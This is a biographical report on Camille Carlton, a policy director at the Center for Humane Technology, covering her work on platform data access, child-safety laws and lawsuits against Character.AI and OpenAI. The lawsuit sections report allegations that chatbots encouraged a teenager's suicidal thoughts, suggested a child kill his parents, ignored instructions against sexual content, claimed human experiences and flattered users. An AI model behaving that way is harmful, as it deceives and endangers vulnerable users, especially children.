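# Professional biography of Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology

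## Education, early jobs and research on platform data, to February 2022

Camille Carlton is a technology-policy advocate at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit that campaigns to change the incentives and design of consumer technology. She is best known for her part in lawsuits over companion chatbots, which are AI products built for continuing, personal conversation. Before that, she worked on social-media reform. Her first prominent publication, in the journal *Science* in February 2022, dealt with whether independent researchers should have a legal right to the data that social-media companies hold.

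Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded CHT in 2018 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. They originally objected to products built to capture attention. A company funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so its designers have a reason to add endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, whether or not users would want them on reflection. If that is right, urging self-control or removing bad posts one at a time will not do much, because the business model keeps rewarding the same designs. The argument reached its largest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which Harris and other former technology-company employees explain how the products influence their users. CHT has since expanded its work to include AI. It still describes that work, on its fellowship page *CHT's Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship*, as connecting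 everyday harms to the "deeper systemic incentives driving them".

### Education and first jobs

Most public information about Carlton's early career comes from short speaker and staff biographies, almost none of which give dates. The fullest is *Camille Carlton*, a profile on The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts. It lists a bachelor's degree in international affairs from Northeastern University in Boston, with a concentration in social entrepreneurship and business. Through Northeastern's study-abroad programme, she did field research in Bali, Indonesia, on social entrepreneurship, poverty, development and immigration.

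Her master's degree is from the London School of Economics (LSE), but profiles describe it differently. The Org lists a Master of Science in Development Management. Seton Hall Law's speaker biography, *Camille Carlton*, gives the subject as "economic development", while the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) staff page, also titled *Camille Carlton*, gives it as "development, with a focus on technology and society". Development Management is probably the formal title, since LSE has taught a degree of that name and the other two versions read like descriptions for a general audience, but no public LSE document confirms this. CHT's wording makes the degree sound closer to her later work than the formal title would, though it may well reflect what she studied, since The Org also lists development, technology and society as her focus at LSE.

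Carlton worked in business before moving into policy. The Org lists marketing and business development jobs at two companies, Smartleaf and Nightingale Apps. These are presumably the jobs in "fintech and healthtech" (software for finance and health care) that SXSW's *Camille Carlton*, a biography for the Texas technology festival, mentions without naming an employer. Neither profile describes her writing software or designing products. The closest she lists to design training is a certificate in user experience, the study of how people use a product, from the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group.

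### Berkeley and the Aspen fellowship

Carlton moved into technology policy at the University of California, Berkeley. The Org lists two roles for her there. One was policy research and communications lead for technology at "BRIE/CITRIS", which combines the names of the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, a research group on trade and technology, and CITRIS, a University of California technology research institute. The other was affiliated scholar at the CITRIS Policy Lab, where she studied how proposed EU and US laws would affect outside researchers' access to data. Seton Hall Law describes her Berkeley work more broadly, as research on platform power and accountability, governance and "shared prosperity". In early 2022, CHT hired her to work in communications.

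CHT also calls her an Aspen Tech Policy Hub fellow. The Aspen Institute set up the Hub in 2019 to teach technologists how government works. Its residential fellowship lasted ten weeks in the San Francisco Bay Area, with four weeks of classes on government structures and advocacy, then six weeks in which fellows developed and promoted their own projects. Carlton is not among the fifteen fellows in the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Tech Policy Hub Announces Third Fellowship Cohort* (2021), nor among the fifteen people whom the Aspen Institute (2023) named as graduates of a shorter course for nonprofits. Her project and dates of attendance are undocumented, so she may have been a fellow before or after she joined CHT.

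### The *Science* article

On 11 February 2022, *Science* published "EU and US legislation seek to open up digital platform data", a three-page policy analysis by Brandie Nonnecke and Carlton. Nonnecke, the lead author, was then director of the CITRIS Policy Lab, which she had founded. Her Tech Policy Press contributor page later listed her as senior director of policy at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. CITRIS reported that she had earlier urged the Biden administration, in a brief for the Day One Project, to protect outside access to platform data. Her examples of its uses included documenting human rights atrocities and exposing foreign attempts to sway voters.

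The problem is clearest with recommender systems, the software that decides which post or video a person sees next. An outsider can read a false story on Facebook but cannot easily find out how many people the system showed it to, why it chose them, or who started the campaign. Nonnecke told Edward Lempinen, who reported on the article for UC Berkeley, that some researchers had learned about these systems through careful experiments, but that the work was difficult. Four months earlier, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had told Congress that the company's leaders knew their products sowed division and put children at risk. Her testimony made the lack of outside evidence an active political issue.

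The companies said they held data back because legislation and regulatory duties were unclear, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke discusses demand for data transparency in Science article*. Nonnecke told Lempinen more bluntly that companies want to protect themselves and their shareholders' value, and do not want to show the world "the skeletons in their closet". Clear rules should be enough if legal uncertainty is the real obstacle, and Nonnecke thought companies might even welcome them, but if the obstacle is self-interest, somebody has to compel the companies to share the data.

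Nonnecke and Carlton argued against relying on voluntary codes mainly because a statute can both clarify and compel. The European Commission already had a Code of Practice on Disinformation that was supposed to support researchers' access, but according to CITRIS's summary, they argued that the larger platforms may not feel bound by anything short of a mandate. Nonnecke acknowledged that some platforms had made sustained efforts to work with independent researchers, but said companies had at times released incomplete data. Under a voluntary arrangement, researchers have little recourse when that happens.

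Later evidence has mostly supported this view. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a collaboration between Meta, Facebook's parent company, and about two dozen prominent academics around the 2020 US election. An independent reanalysis found that the research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm during the study period. The collaboration's official outside observer concluded that researchers need regulation that guarantees independent work. This is only one case, but it is telling because Meta had voluntarily given researchers unusually generous access.

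Nonnecke and Carlton examined two proposals. One was the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU bill that the European Parliament had passed and the member states were reviewing. According to Lempinen, it would require the largest platforms to assess the social, economic and political risks arising from their systems and act to reduce them. Government bodies and researchers could audit those assessments and the underlying data. The platforms would have to provide data on the risks, on how their recommendation algorithms work and how accurate they are, and on how they moderate content and handle complaints.

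The US proposal was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which members of both parties had introduced in Congress in December 2021. The authors called it "the most comprehensive" bill of its kind yet proposed in the United States. It split the work between two federal agencies:

- Researchers would submit a proposal to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic science and would judge whether the project deserved approval.
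- For approved projects, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, would work with the platform to manage the release of data.
- Separately, the Commission could order platforms to disclose information that would help researchers, journalists and others judge whether the companies were harming society.

A public agency, rather than the company under study, would therefore decide which research went ahead. Both proposals were also meant to protect individual users' identities, and both gave companies ways to shield trade secrets.

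In Lempinen's interview, Nonnecke worried that cybersecurity and infrastructure requirements would limit access to rich universities and narrow the range of people asking questions. She also recommended that platforms hand over metadata and context with the data, including a record of any cleaning or modification before release. Without that record, a researcher may mistake the company's editing for users' behaviour. These points come from Nonnecke, the only author Lempinen quotes, and nothing public shows how she and Carlton divided the writing. The article matches the research topic that The Org gives for Carlton's time at the Policy Lab.

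*Can we fix access to platform data*, published in the academic journal *Internet Policy Review*, cites Nonnecke and Carlton on the DSA's new right of access. The CITRIS Policy Lab (2023) also cited their paper in advice to the EU. The lab went beyond data access, asking that outside auditors have the right to run experiments on platforms, such as showing two groups of users different versions of a feature. It argued that observation alone cannot reliably answer causal questions, for instance how social media contributes to polarization.

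### What became of the two laws

The EU adopted the DSA on 19 October 2022 (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, *Seeing in the dark*, 2026). *Platform Researcher Access Tools & The Brussels Effect*, an undated Tech Policy Press article, reported that PATA was stuck in Congress and that a US mandate was unlikely in the near future. According to Scott and Seiling's *In Critical Condition* (2025), the DSA still contained the only legally mandated access scheme anywhere as of November 2025, and a British one was due in 2027 at the earliest.

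Article 40 of the DSA, which covers services with more than 45 million users in the EU, opened two routes for researchers to get platform data. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible material, such as a library of public posts. For non-public data, they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent national authority that checks the application and acts as go-between. Vetted researchers can ask for account metadata and for information on how a platform selects and tests its algorithms, according to *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*. Coimisiún na Meán notes in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that access had previously depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives.

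The Commission adopted the detailed rules for access to non-public data only in July 2025, and Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in late February 2026, four years after the *Science* article. Platforms themselves vet applications for public data. Scott and Seiling found that X's application form had 11 required fields and Meta's had 53 questions, including one about the applicant's date of birth. Most decisions came within one or two months, but some researchers reported waiting more than 200 days. Comparisons with independently collected data showed that researchers who were granted access often received incomplete or inaccurate data.

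So a mandate turned out to be necessary but not enough. Companies that disliked sharing data voluntarily have also been slow to share it when required. Since 2022 they have had a new reason to withhold it, because posts and comments are now valuable for training AI models and they do not want competitors to have them. Nonnecke's worry about poorer institutions has also held up. Pierri and colleagues describe a circle in which researchers need data to win grants, and need grants to pay for the time and legal help it takes to apply for data.

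### Joining CHT

Carlton was already at CHT when the article came out. Lempinen identified her on publication day as the organisation's communications manager, and CITRIS used the same title in a post that a CITRIS news listing dates to 2 March 2022. These are the earliest dated records of her at CHT, and her exact starting date is undocumented. They fall about seventeen months after the release of *The Social Dilemma*, so nothing connects her with the film. It is also unclear whether she did the research for the article before moving to CHT or while working there.

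Her move to CHT looks like a natural step. CHT needed someone to explain technology policy to the public, and she had marketing experience, a degree touching on technology and society, and a Berkeley job that combined policy research with communications. Her own explanation seems to have been more personal. In a 2026 TEDxMiami talk, she apparently traced her work at CHT to the time, about a decade earlier, when political polarization began to affect family gatherings and social media was changing how people dealt with one another. This account comes from Recall's *The Future of Human Meaning* (2026), a software-generated summary of the video, so the wording is not hers, and it is unclear whether she was speaking of her own family.

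The explanation is plausible but calls for some caution, because she recounted the motive years later to a general audience. "About a decade earlier" would be around 2016, but without dates for her degrees and first jobs, it is unclear whether the worry came before her turn to technology policy or grew out of it. The worry does fit the research she chose, since how far social media drives people apart was one of the questions that outsiders could not answer properly without the companies' data.

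## From social-media reform to AI policy, 2022 to mid-2024

Within about fifteen months of the *Science* article, Carlton had moved from communications manager to a policy job at CHT. An undated profile on The Org lists Tristan Harris as her manager and gives her title as "Senior Policy & Communications Manager", which looks like an intermediate step. By 25 May 2023 she was senior policy manager, according to the byline of Carlton and Neikrie's *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform* (2023), her main early article on AI.

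She probably became policy director between April and November 2024. Mashable's *Is AI good or bad?* (2024), published on 17 April, still identified her as a senior policy manager. CHT introduced her as policy director in *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), the transcript of a 7 November podcast episode, but it may have written that introduction later, when it posted the transcript. The most reliable date for the new title is therefore 10 December, when it appeared in a Tech Justice Law Project press release, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI's Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024). It is unclear whether she was promoted before CHT's first companion-chatbot case, which began in October 2024. According to Seton Hall Law, the policy director steers CHT's policy strategy.

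### CHT changes subject

The Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* page, a dated list of articles and appearances, gives only a rough picture of Carlton's work, because CHT chose the entries and left out the *Science* article. Two items from 2022 name her. One is a December article in *The Hill Times*, a political newspaper in Canada, about Canadian lawmakers looking abroad for ways to regulate social media. The other is a June report on AI and human rights from the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, so she had some involvement with AI before ChatGPT came out that November.

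Her name does not appear on the list again until late May 2023. Over the next twelve months it appears in fifteen entries, including one from May 2024 in CHT's later version of the list. Eight are about AI, and six are about children's safety or data privacy. The remaining one is a *New York Times* piece by a writer who swapped a smartphone for a flip phone.

CHT's own shift from social media to AI explains the timing. In *The AI Dilemma*, a talk CHT posted online on 5 April 2023, Harris and Raskin presented social media as society's first encounter with AI, through the algorithms that choose what people see. They presented generative AI, which produces text, images and audio, as the second. Carlton and her co-author relied on the same comparison in an article seven weeks later, but they were more interested in legislation.

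### The lessons of social media

Her co-author, Jamie Neikrie, was legislative lead of the Council for Responsible Social Media at Issue One, a US political-reform group. CHT's press list includes coverage of the council's October 2022 launch, so the two organisations probably had some contact before the article.

Carlton and Neikrie were responding to a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress had failed to act on social media and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. Carlton and Neikrie agreed, and tried to work out what that would involve.

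They begin with what generative AI and social media have in common. Generative AI needs enormous computing power and long, expensive research, which favours the large companies that already dominated social media. Its developers also trained it partly on what users had posted to those platforms. The products were merging too. Snapchat had put a chatbot called My AI at the top of its subscribers' friend lists, and within days the chatbot was giving young teenagers dangerous advice.

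Many of the harms they expected from AI were therefore familiar, such as fraud, election manipulation, unsuitable content for children and worsening mental health. Cheap synthetic content would make these harder to control, because moderators already struggled to keep up with what people posted. Carlton and Neikrie also mentioned less familiar dangers, including models that could find security flaws or design chemical weapons. They thought Congress had little time to act before AI became so embedded in the economy and politics that nobody could hold its makers to account.

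They then drew three lessons from the campaign for social-media regulation:

- **Regulate design.** Rules should cover how a company builds its product, since policing individual pieces of content leaves the cause in place. Their models were California's Age-Appropriate Design Code and the federal Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make companies build in protections for children from the start.
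- **Let outsiders look inside.** Their model was PATA, the data-access bill from the *Science* article. The AI equivalent would cover training data and let outsiders test models freely, without a script agreed in advance.
- **Change the business model.** KOSA and the California code impose a duty of care, an obligation to prevent and reduce harm to minors. A third federal bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would limit what data companies could collect and what they could use it for.

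Their requests to Congress were fairly modest. They wanted it to strengthen existing bills on privacy, transparency, children's safety, algorithmic impact assessments and competition, and to make clear that these applied to generative AI. They said new problems such as AI-enabled identity theft would need new rules, but did not draft any. They also welcomed the senators' interest in licensing and "updated liability frameworks", and liability became central to Carlton's later work.

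The lesson about business models is the least convincing. A duty of care makes harm more expensive, but a company subject to one can still make its money from attention. The comparison between social media and AI was also loose on this point in 2023, when social media ran on advertising and OpenAI was selling ChatGPT subscriptions. Carlton and Neikrie could reply that a subscription business also gains from a product people find hard to put down, which is plausible, but they don't make that argument in the article.

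A larger weakness is that the "lessons" came from proposals. None of the three federal bills had become law, and the California code was not due to take effect until July 2024, so there was hardly any evidence of how well the campaign's ideas for regulating social media worked.

### An objection to the analogy

In January 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, attacked this kind of argument. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* does not mention Carlton, but its criticism applies to her article.

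ITIF mainly argues that nobody knows whether early regulation would have made social media better. People disagreed about what "better" meant, since some wanted platforms to remove more controversial posts and others wanted fewer removed. Even when they shared a goal, such as a national privacy law, they deadlocked over details like whether individuals could sue. Laws can also backfire, and ITIF expects greater liability would lead platforms to censor more. It says AI's effects in 20 years are as unpredictable now as social media's were 20 years ago, and that premature rules could cause the United States to lose ground to China. ITIF therefore concludes that government should start with specific harms and weigh each remedy against AI's benefits.

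Carlton and Neikrie's focus on design answers part of this, because people who disagree about political posts can still agree that strangers should not be able to message a 12-year-old. Their call for outside access also fits ITIF's point about uncertainty. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, there is more reason to let researchers watch it early. They named specific harms too, and one of them, a chatbot giving teenagers dangerous advice, seems to meet ITIF's own test for considering regulation.

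Their answer on gridlock is weaker. Their plan relied on Congress passing bills that it had repeatedly failed to pass, and they admitted that public support for regulating social media had often produced no results. Three years later Congress was stalling on AI too, as the title of Tulfo and Liu's *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (2026) suggests. The comparison with social media is a good reason to study AI's harms early and act on those already visible, but it cannot show that any particular law would have worked.

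### Speaking about AI

Carlton sounded more hopeful about Congress that summer. She told the *New York Times* that it "is taking the issue really seriously". Philbrick's *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?* (2023), which quoted her, also noted that CHT regularly met lawmakers.

In October 2023 Business Insider named Carlton to its AI 100, a list of leading people in AI. Business Insider India shows her in the media category, alongside Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Elham Tabassi of NIST, the US standards agency. The category included both people who used AI in media and people who checked that its outputs were accurate, safe and fair, and Carlton was presumably in the second group. The entry doesn't explain why she was chosen, and it gets her employer's name wrong. Her inclusion shows that the press had noticed her within five months of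 her first article on AI regulation, but it isn't evidence that she had influenced any policy.

Two months later, just after Meta and IBM launched an alliance to promote open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, Carlton told the Associated Press that releasing such models to the public was "completely irresponsible" as long as there were no guardrails. The same story, O'Brien's *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (2023), also reports the opposing view. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that only open systems could reflect all human knowledge, and accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would concentrate power in their own hands. An IBM executive called the warnings about openness a classic attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors.

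Carlton had argued for opening up the platforms, but an open model release differs from PATA in who gets access. PATA would have given data to researchers whose projects a public agency had approved, while a downloadable model gives outside researchers about as much access as they could want and also reaches people who want to strip out the safeguards. She objected to open releases that lacked guardrails, but her quoted remarks do not explain which guardrails would be enough for a model that its maker cannot take back.

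Her fullest comments from this period are in the Mashable article. Without denying that AI might bring large benefits, she objected to using them as a reason to delay regulation, because she thought inequality, polarization, bias and damage to mental health were already getting worse. If AI finds a cure for cancer, she asked, will that come before or after inequality has caused "complete social unrest"? She wanted people to ask who would benefit from AI, when, and what harm it would do, instead of whether it was good or bad overall.

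The question about timing is useful, because a large benefit in 2040 does little for someone harmed in 2024. It also applies to regulation, because if regulation delays a cure, some people will die waiting for it. Carlton did not discuss those deaths. She worried mostly about society as it already was, and said little in these interviews about AI escaping human control, which other critics of the industry were emphasising at the time.

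### Children's safety in the states

Carlton continued to work on social media during this period, mostly at the state level. By January 2024, at least 15 states had passed or were pursuing laws on children's online safety and privacy, according to Roll Call's *Advocates push for federal online safety laws as states take lead* (2024). CHT had helped lead the campaign for the California code and was promoting similar laws elsewhere.

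On 19 September 2023, Carlton spoke at an Illinois Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in Chicago on Senate Bill 1126, which would have created a design code for services minors were likely to use. The bill's Republican sponsor, Senator Sue Rezin, named her among the experts in a press release, *Rezin brings together national social media experts to testify*. Carlton supported the bill because it dealt only with things "that companies themselves control", such as algorithms and the collection of personal data. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, was also a witness. His firm later represented families in a chatbot case on which CHT advised.

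When a senator at the hearing asked what the measure would cost schools, nobody could give an exact figure, The Center Square reported. A federal judge had blocked the California code on free-speech grounds the day before.

Free speech was also the main issue in Vermont, where Carlton worked with Casey Mock, CHT's chief policy officer. Mock had spent nearly four years on Amazon's public policy team and had led the Vermont Economic Progress Council as an appointee of Governor Phil Scott, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Casey Mock*. The Vermont bill would give young users the highest privacy settings by default, stop strangers from messaging children and ban the sale of children's personal information. WSHU's *Capitol Recap* (2024) quotes Mock comparing the bill to a building code, which requires smoke detectors and fire escapes but leaves the look of the building to the architect.

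Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group funded by companies including Meta, Amazon and Google, told WSHU that the bill "bans speech" because it would control how platforms organise and promote content. He predicted that the courts would block it. Carlton replied that nothing in the bill banned speech or content, and that it addressed only "privacy features and design features".

Carlton's distinction between design and content holds up well for some of the bill but is much less certain for recommendation algorithms. Privacy settings and limits on messages from strangers apply whatever anyone is saying, whereas designing a feed partly means deciding which posts people see first. In July 2024 the US Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that curating other people's posts can be protected expression, though it did not decide whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

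In 2024, Governor Scott vetoed a broad data-privacy bill containing the code, despite his history with Mock, partly because he feared expensive lawsuits. Lawmakers passed a new version the next year, according to NHPR's *Hoping to protect kids from Big Tech, Vermont lawmakers pass 'Kids Code'* (2025), and it became law as the Vermont Legislature's *S.69 (Act 63)*. It is unclear whether Carlton testified in Vermont in 2024. Her colleague Lizzie Irwin gave CHT's testimony there in February 2025.

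Carlton's documented role in the Senate's child-safety hearings was as a commentator. On 31 January 2024, the Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord, according to Pluribus News' *States push ahead on online safety as tech sues*. CHT's press list includes her appearances that day on Bloomberg and on *Top Story with Tom Llamas*, an NBC news programme, to discuss the hearing.

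## The chatbot lawsuits and the case for product liability, 2024 to January 2026

Carlton and Neikrie mentioned liability only in passing in their 2023 article. Liability became Carlton's main subject in October 2024, when a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's death and CHT advised the mother's lawyers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. For about ten months he had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters, imitation celebrities and characters they create. He grew attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, told it about suicidal thoughts, and exchanged messages with it shortly before he died. According to the complaint, as summarised in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida,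 his parents had taken him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. His mother, Megan Garcia, discovered the relationship only after his death, ABA Journal reported in *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

Garcia, a lawyer herself, contacted Meetali Jain in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026). Jain founded the Tech Justice Law Project, which brings lawsuits intended to change how the law treats technology companies. She told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026) that she had come to this work "accidentally", after years in human-rights and civil-rights law. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in November 2024, she said she had been waiting for a concrete case of harm from AI and had expected it to involve a child. Matthew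 Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, also represented Garcia. Bergman had testified alongside Carlton in Illinois.

Sources give different dates for Garcia's lawsuit. Law360's case history, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, dates the filing to Tuesday 22 October 2024, while her lawyers' press release, the Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, gives Wednesday. CHT's account gives November, perhaps because of the amended complaint that Tech Policy Press lists as filed on 9 November.

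She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her complaint alleged that the founders had developed a conversational model at Google, and that Google had refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies, and Google later supplied it with computing power. In August 2024 Google licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. A Google spokesman told ABA Journal that the two companies were unrelated and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

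Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### What CHT and Carlton did

CHT was an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI, CHT researched the app's design, looked for similar psychological risks in competing chatbots, and taught the lawyers how the technology worked. It also helped publicize the case, and by June 2025 it had counted more than 150 news stories about it. CHT staff raised the case with policymakers, including at the European Commission and at a conference of state attorneys general.

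CHT was therefore both an adviser and a campaigner, and its research should be read as coming from one side. Nobody cross-examined CHT about that research, because the case never reached trial.

Carlton was the main public face of this work, though her colleagues Pete Furlong and Casey Mock also appeared in the press at the time. The clearest evidence that she did more than comment is her reference on the podcast to "all of our testing" of the app. Jain said that in one test, the team created characters with instructions not to kiss or engage in sexual activity, but the chatbots did so within minutes. Neither Carlton nor Jain said how many trials were run, and "our" could mean CHT, the lawyers or both.

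A May 2025 byline described Carlton as "a technical expert in the case". Her background is in policy and communications, so she probably explained product design to the lawyers rather than inspecting the model's code. There is no public evidence that she testified or signed an expert report.

### A chatbot as a defective product

A plaintiff who claims strict product liability must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that the maker was careless or intended harm. In a design-defect claim, the flaw is in the product's design, so every copy has it. Garcia's lawyers pointed out that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, let users exclude indecent content, or provide reporting mechanisms, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms.

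US courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, but software can qualify if the complaint is about how it works. In a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, a plaintiff hit by one of its drivers argued that the app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design rather than any idea it expressed. Garcia's lawyers needed a similar argument for software whose main output is words.

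Carlton made that argument on the podcast, saying the case asserted that "artificial intelligence is a product" and that companies should answer for releasing it without safety features. Her main example was anthropomorphic design. She said the company had trained its model to be highly personal and to claim human experiences, so a chatbot might apologise for a slow reply by saying it had been having dinner. She called this "fully unnecessary". She was most shocked by how gradually attachment formed, through months of small messages such as a plea never to leave.

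She thought the harm was foreseeable because both founders had co-written a Google research paper about people attributing human qualities to AI. She also rejected the idea that users were responsible for the characters they had "created". Users could supply a name, a picture and some general instructions, but the company had built the underlying model, and the tests suggested that the model could override those instructions.

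Carlton's account of the incentives explains why a company without advertising would want to hold people's attention, which her 2023 article had not done. Character.AI sold a $9.99 monthly subscription, and she said its terms let it retrain its model on whatever users typed. Long, intimate conversations were therefore valuable even without advertisers.

CHT also argued that safer designs were available. Michigan Public (2024) reported that after Garcia sued, the company added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention hotline if they mention self-harm. This gives CHT's argument some support, because the company could probably have added the pop-up earlier. Nobody can know whether that would have saved Sewell, and Jain acknowledged on the podcast that other factors in Sewell's life may have played a part.

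One of Carlton's claims went well beyond the evidence. Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in public datasets used to train AI models, and she said such material was "likely" in Character.AI's model. She inferred this from general industry practice, although Jain had just said that they did not know what data the company used.

A broader objection is that strict liability may keep useful products off the market. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that courts see the injury in front of them but not the benefits spread across everyone else. This is a serious worry for AI in general, but less so for a chatbot's pretence of having eaten dinner, because users would lose little without it, although some adults presumably enjoy the illusion.

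### The Texas families

On 9 December 2024, two Texas families sued the same companies and founders in federal court, with the same two legal teams and CHT again as consultant. The Tech Justice Law Project said that chatbots had encouraged one of the children, J.F., to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents was a justified response to limits on his screen time. His mother, A.F., later told a Senate subcommittee that she was the second person in the country to bring a product-liability suit against an AI company (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025).

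Carlton accused Character.AI of releasing "an addictive product" with "total disregard for user safety". The Center for Humane Technology (CHT)'s *In the Press* lists her in four news stories that week, two of them about a Texas investigation of Character.AI and other technology companies. CHT saw the second suit as evidence that Sewell's experience was not isolated. The suit makes that more plausible, but a handful of lawsuits is not enough to determine how often such conversations happen among millions of users.

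### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case in January 2025. It argued that her claims would impose liability for "expressive content" and violate its users' right to "engage in and receive protected speech", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The company compared her suit to one from the 1980s, in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. It argued that courts protect books, songs and games even when someone comes to harm after using them, and should treat a new medium the same way.

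Carlton spoke to several news outlets around the hearing on 28 April. In May she and Jain published a reply in Mashable, *Character.AI opens a back door to free speech rights for chatbots*. They argued that speech needs a speaker with something to express, and that a model that selects words by probability has no such intent, so its users have no speech to receive. They also warned that a win for the company would be a first step towards legal personhood for AI, and linked this to AI companies' research into whether their models might deserve moral consideration.

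The warning about personhood is the weaker part of their reply. The company relied on its users' rights, and a court can protect what people read without giving rights to the chatbot that produced it.

### The ruling of 21 May 2025

Judge Anne Conway's order, signed on 20 May and filed the next day, let most of the case continue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective, that it caused Sewell's death or that anyone was liable. She decided the following:

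- Character Technologies could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words produced by a language model count as expression.
- The app was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.
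- Garcia could pursue Google both as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting Character Technologies.
- The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Garcia had already agreed to drop Alphabet.
- The founders stayed in the case for the time being. They could challenge the court's jurisdiction over them again after 90 days, during which Garcia could gather evidence on the point.

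In Center for Humane Technology's *Statement from the Tech Justice Law Project*, Carlton called the ruling "the most significant challenge yet" to Silicon Valley's culture of profiting from harmful AI products. That is a fair description, since few courts had considered such claims, but her allies have sometimes overstated what Conway decided. Center for Humane Technology wrote that Conway "pierced the corporate veil", meaning that she held the founders personally answerable for their company. Conway had only postponed that question, and Law360 reports that one founder tried again in August to leave the case. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* credits Conway with concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. But she agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia's lawyers proposed comes from the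 law on expressive conduct, such as flag-burning, though she added that all speech must be expressive.

Civil-liberties groups thought she had been too quick. In June, the free-speech organisation FIRE supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that people use AI to express themselves as they use any other tool, and that higher courts should be able to rule at once because the order could otherwise stand for years while the case went through trial. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a separate brief jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that without First Amendment protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

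The EFF's example is a good reason to reject the position, roughly Jain and Carlton's, that AI output is never speech. But Garcia did not need to win that point. The law professor Mary Anne Franks said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that even speech is not automatically protected. And a duty to check ages or respond to a suicidal child does not depend on what opinions a chatbot expresses.

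Anthropomorphic design, the part Carlton emphasised most, is harder to treat purely as a design issue, because a chatbot's claim to have had dinner is both a design choice and a sentence. Conway dealt with this overlap by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A higher court might not have accepted that, since almost anything a chatbot writes results from some choice about its design.

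### Raine v. OpenAI

CHT also had a role in the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. The law firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project represented the family, with "technical expertise" from CHT, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI states that CHT consulted only on the launch of the case, which suggests a smaller role than in Garcia's.

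Carlton's documented part is a statement in the press release, where she said companies were racing to "monetize user attention and intimacy" and "must be held liable when their products cause harm". The case extended her argument from an app built for role-play to a general-purpose assistant. CHT again blamed human-like design, along with the chatbot's memory and its tendency to flatter and agree.

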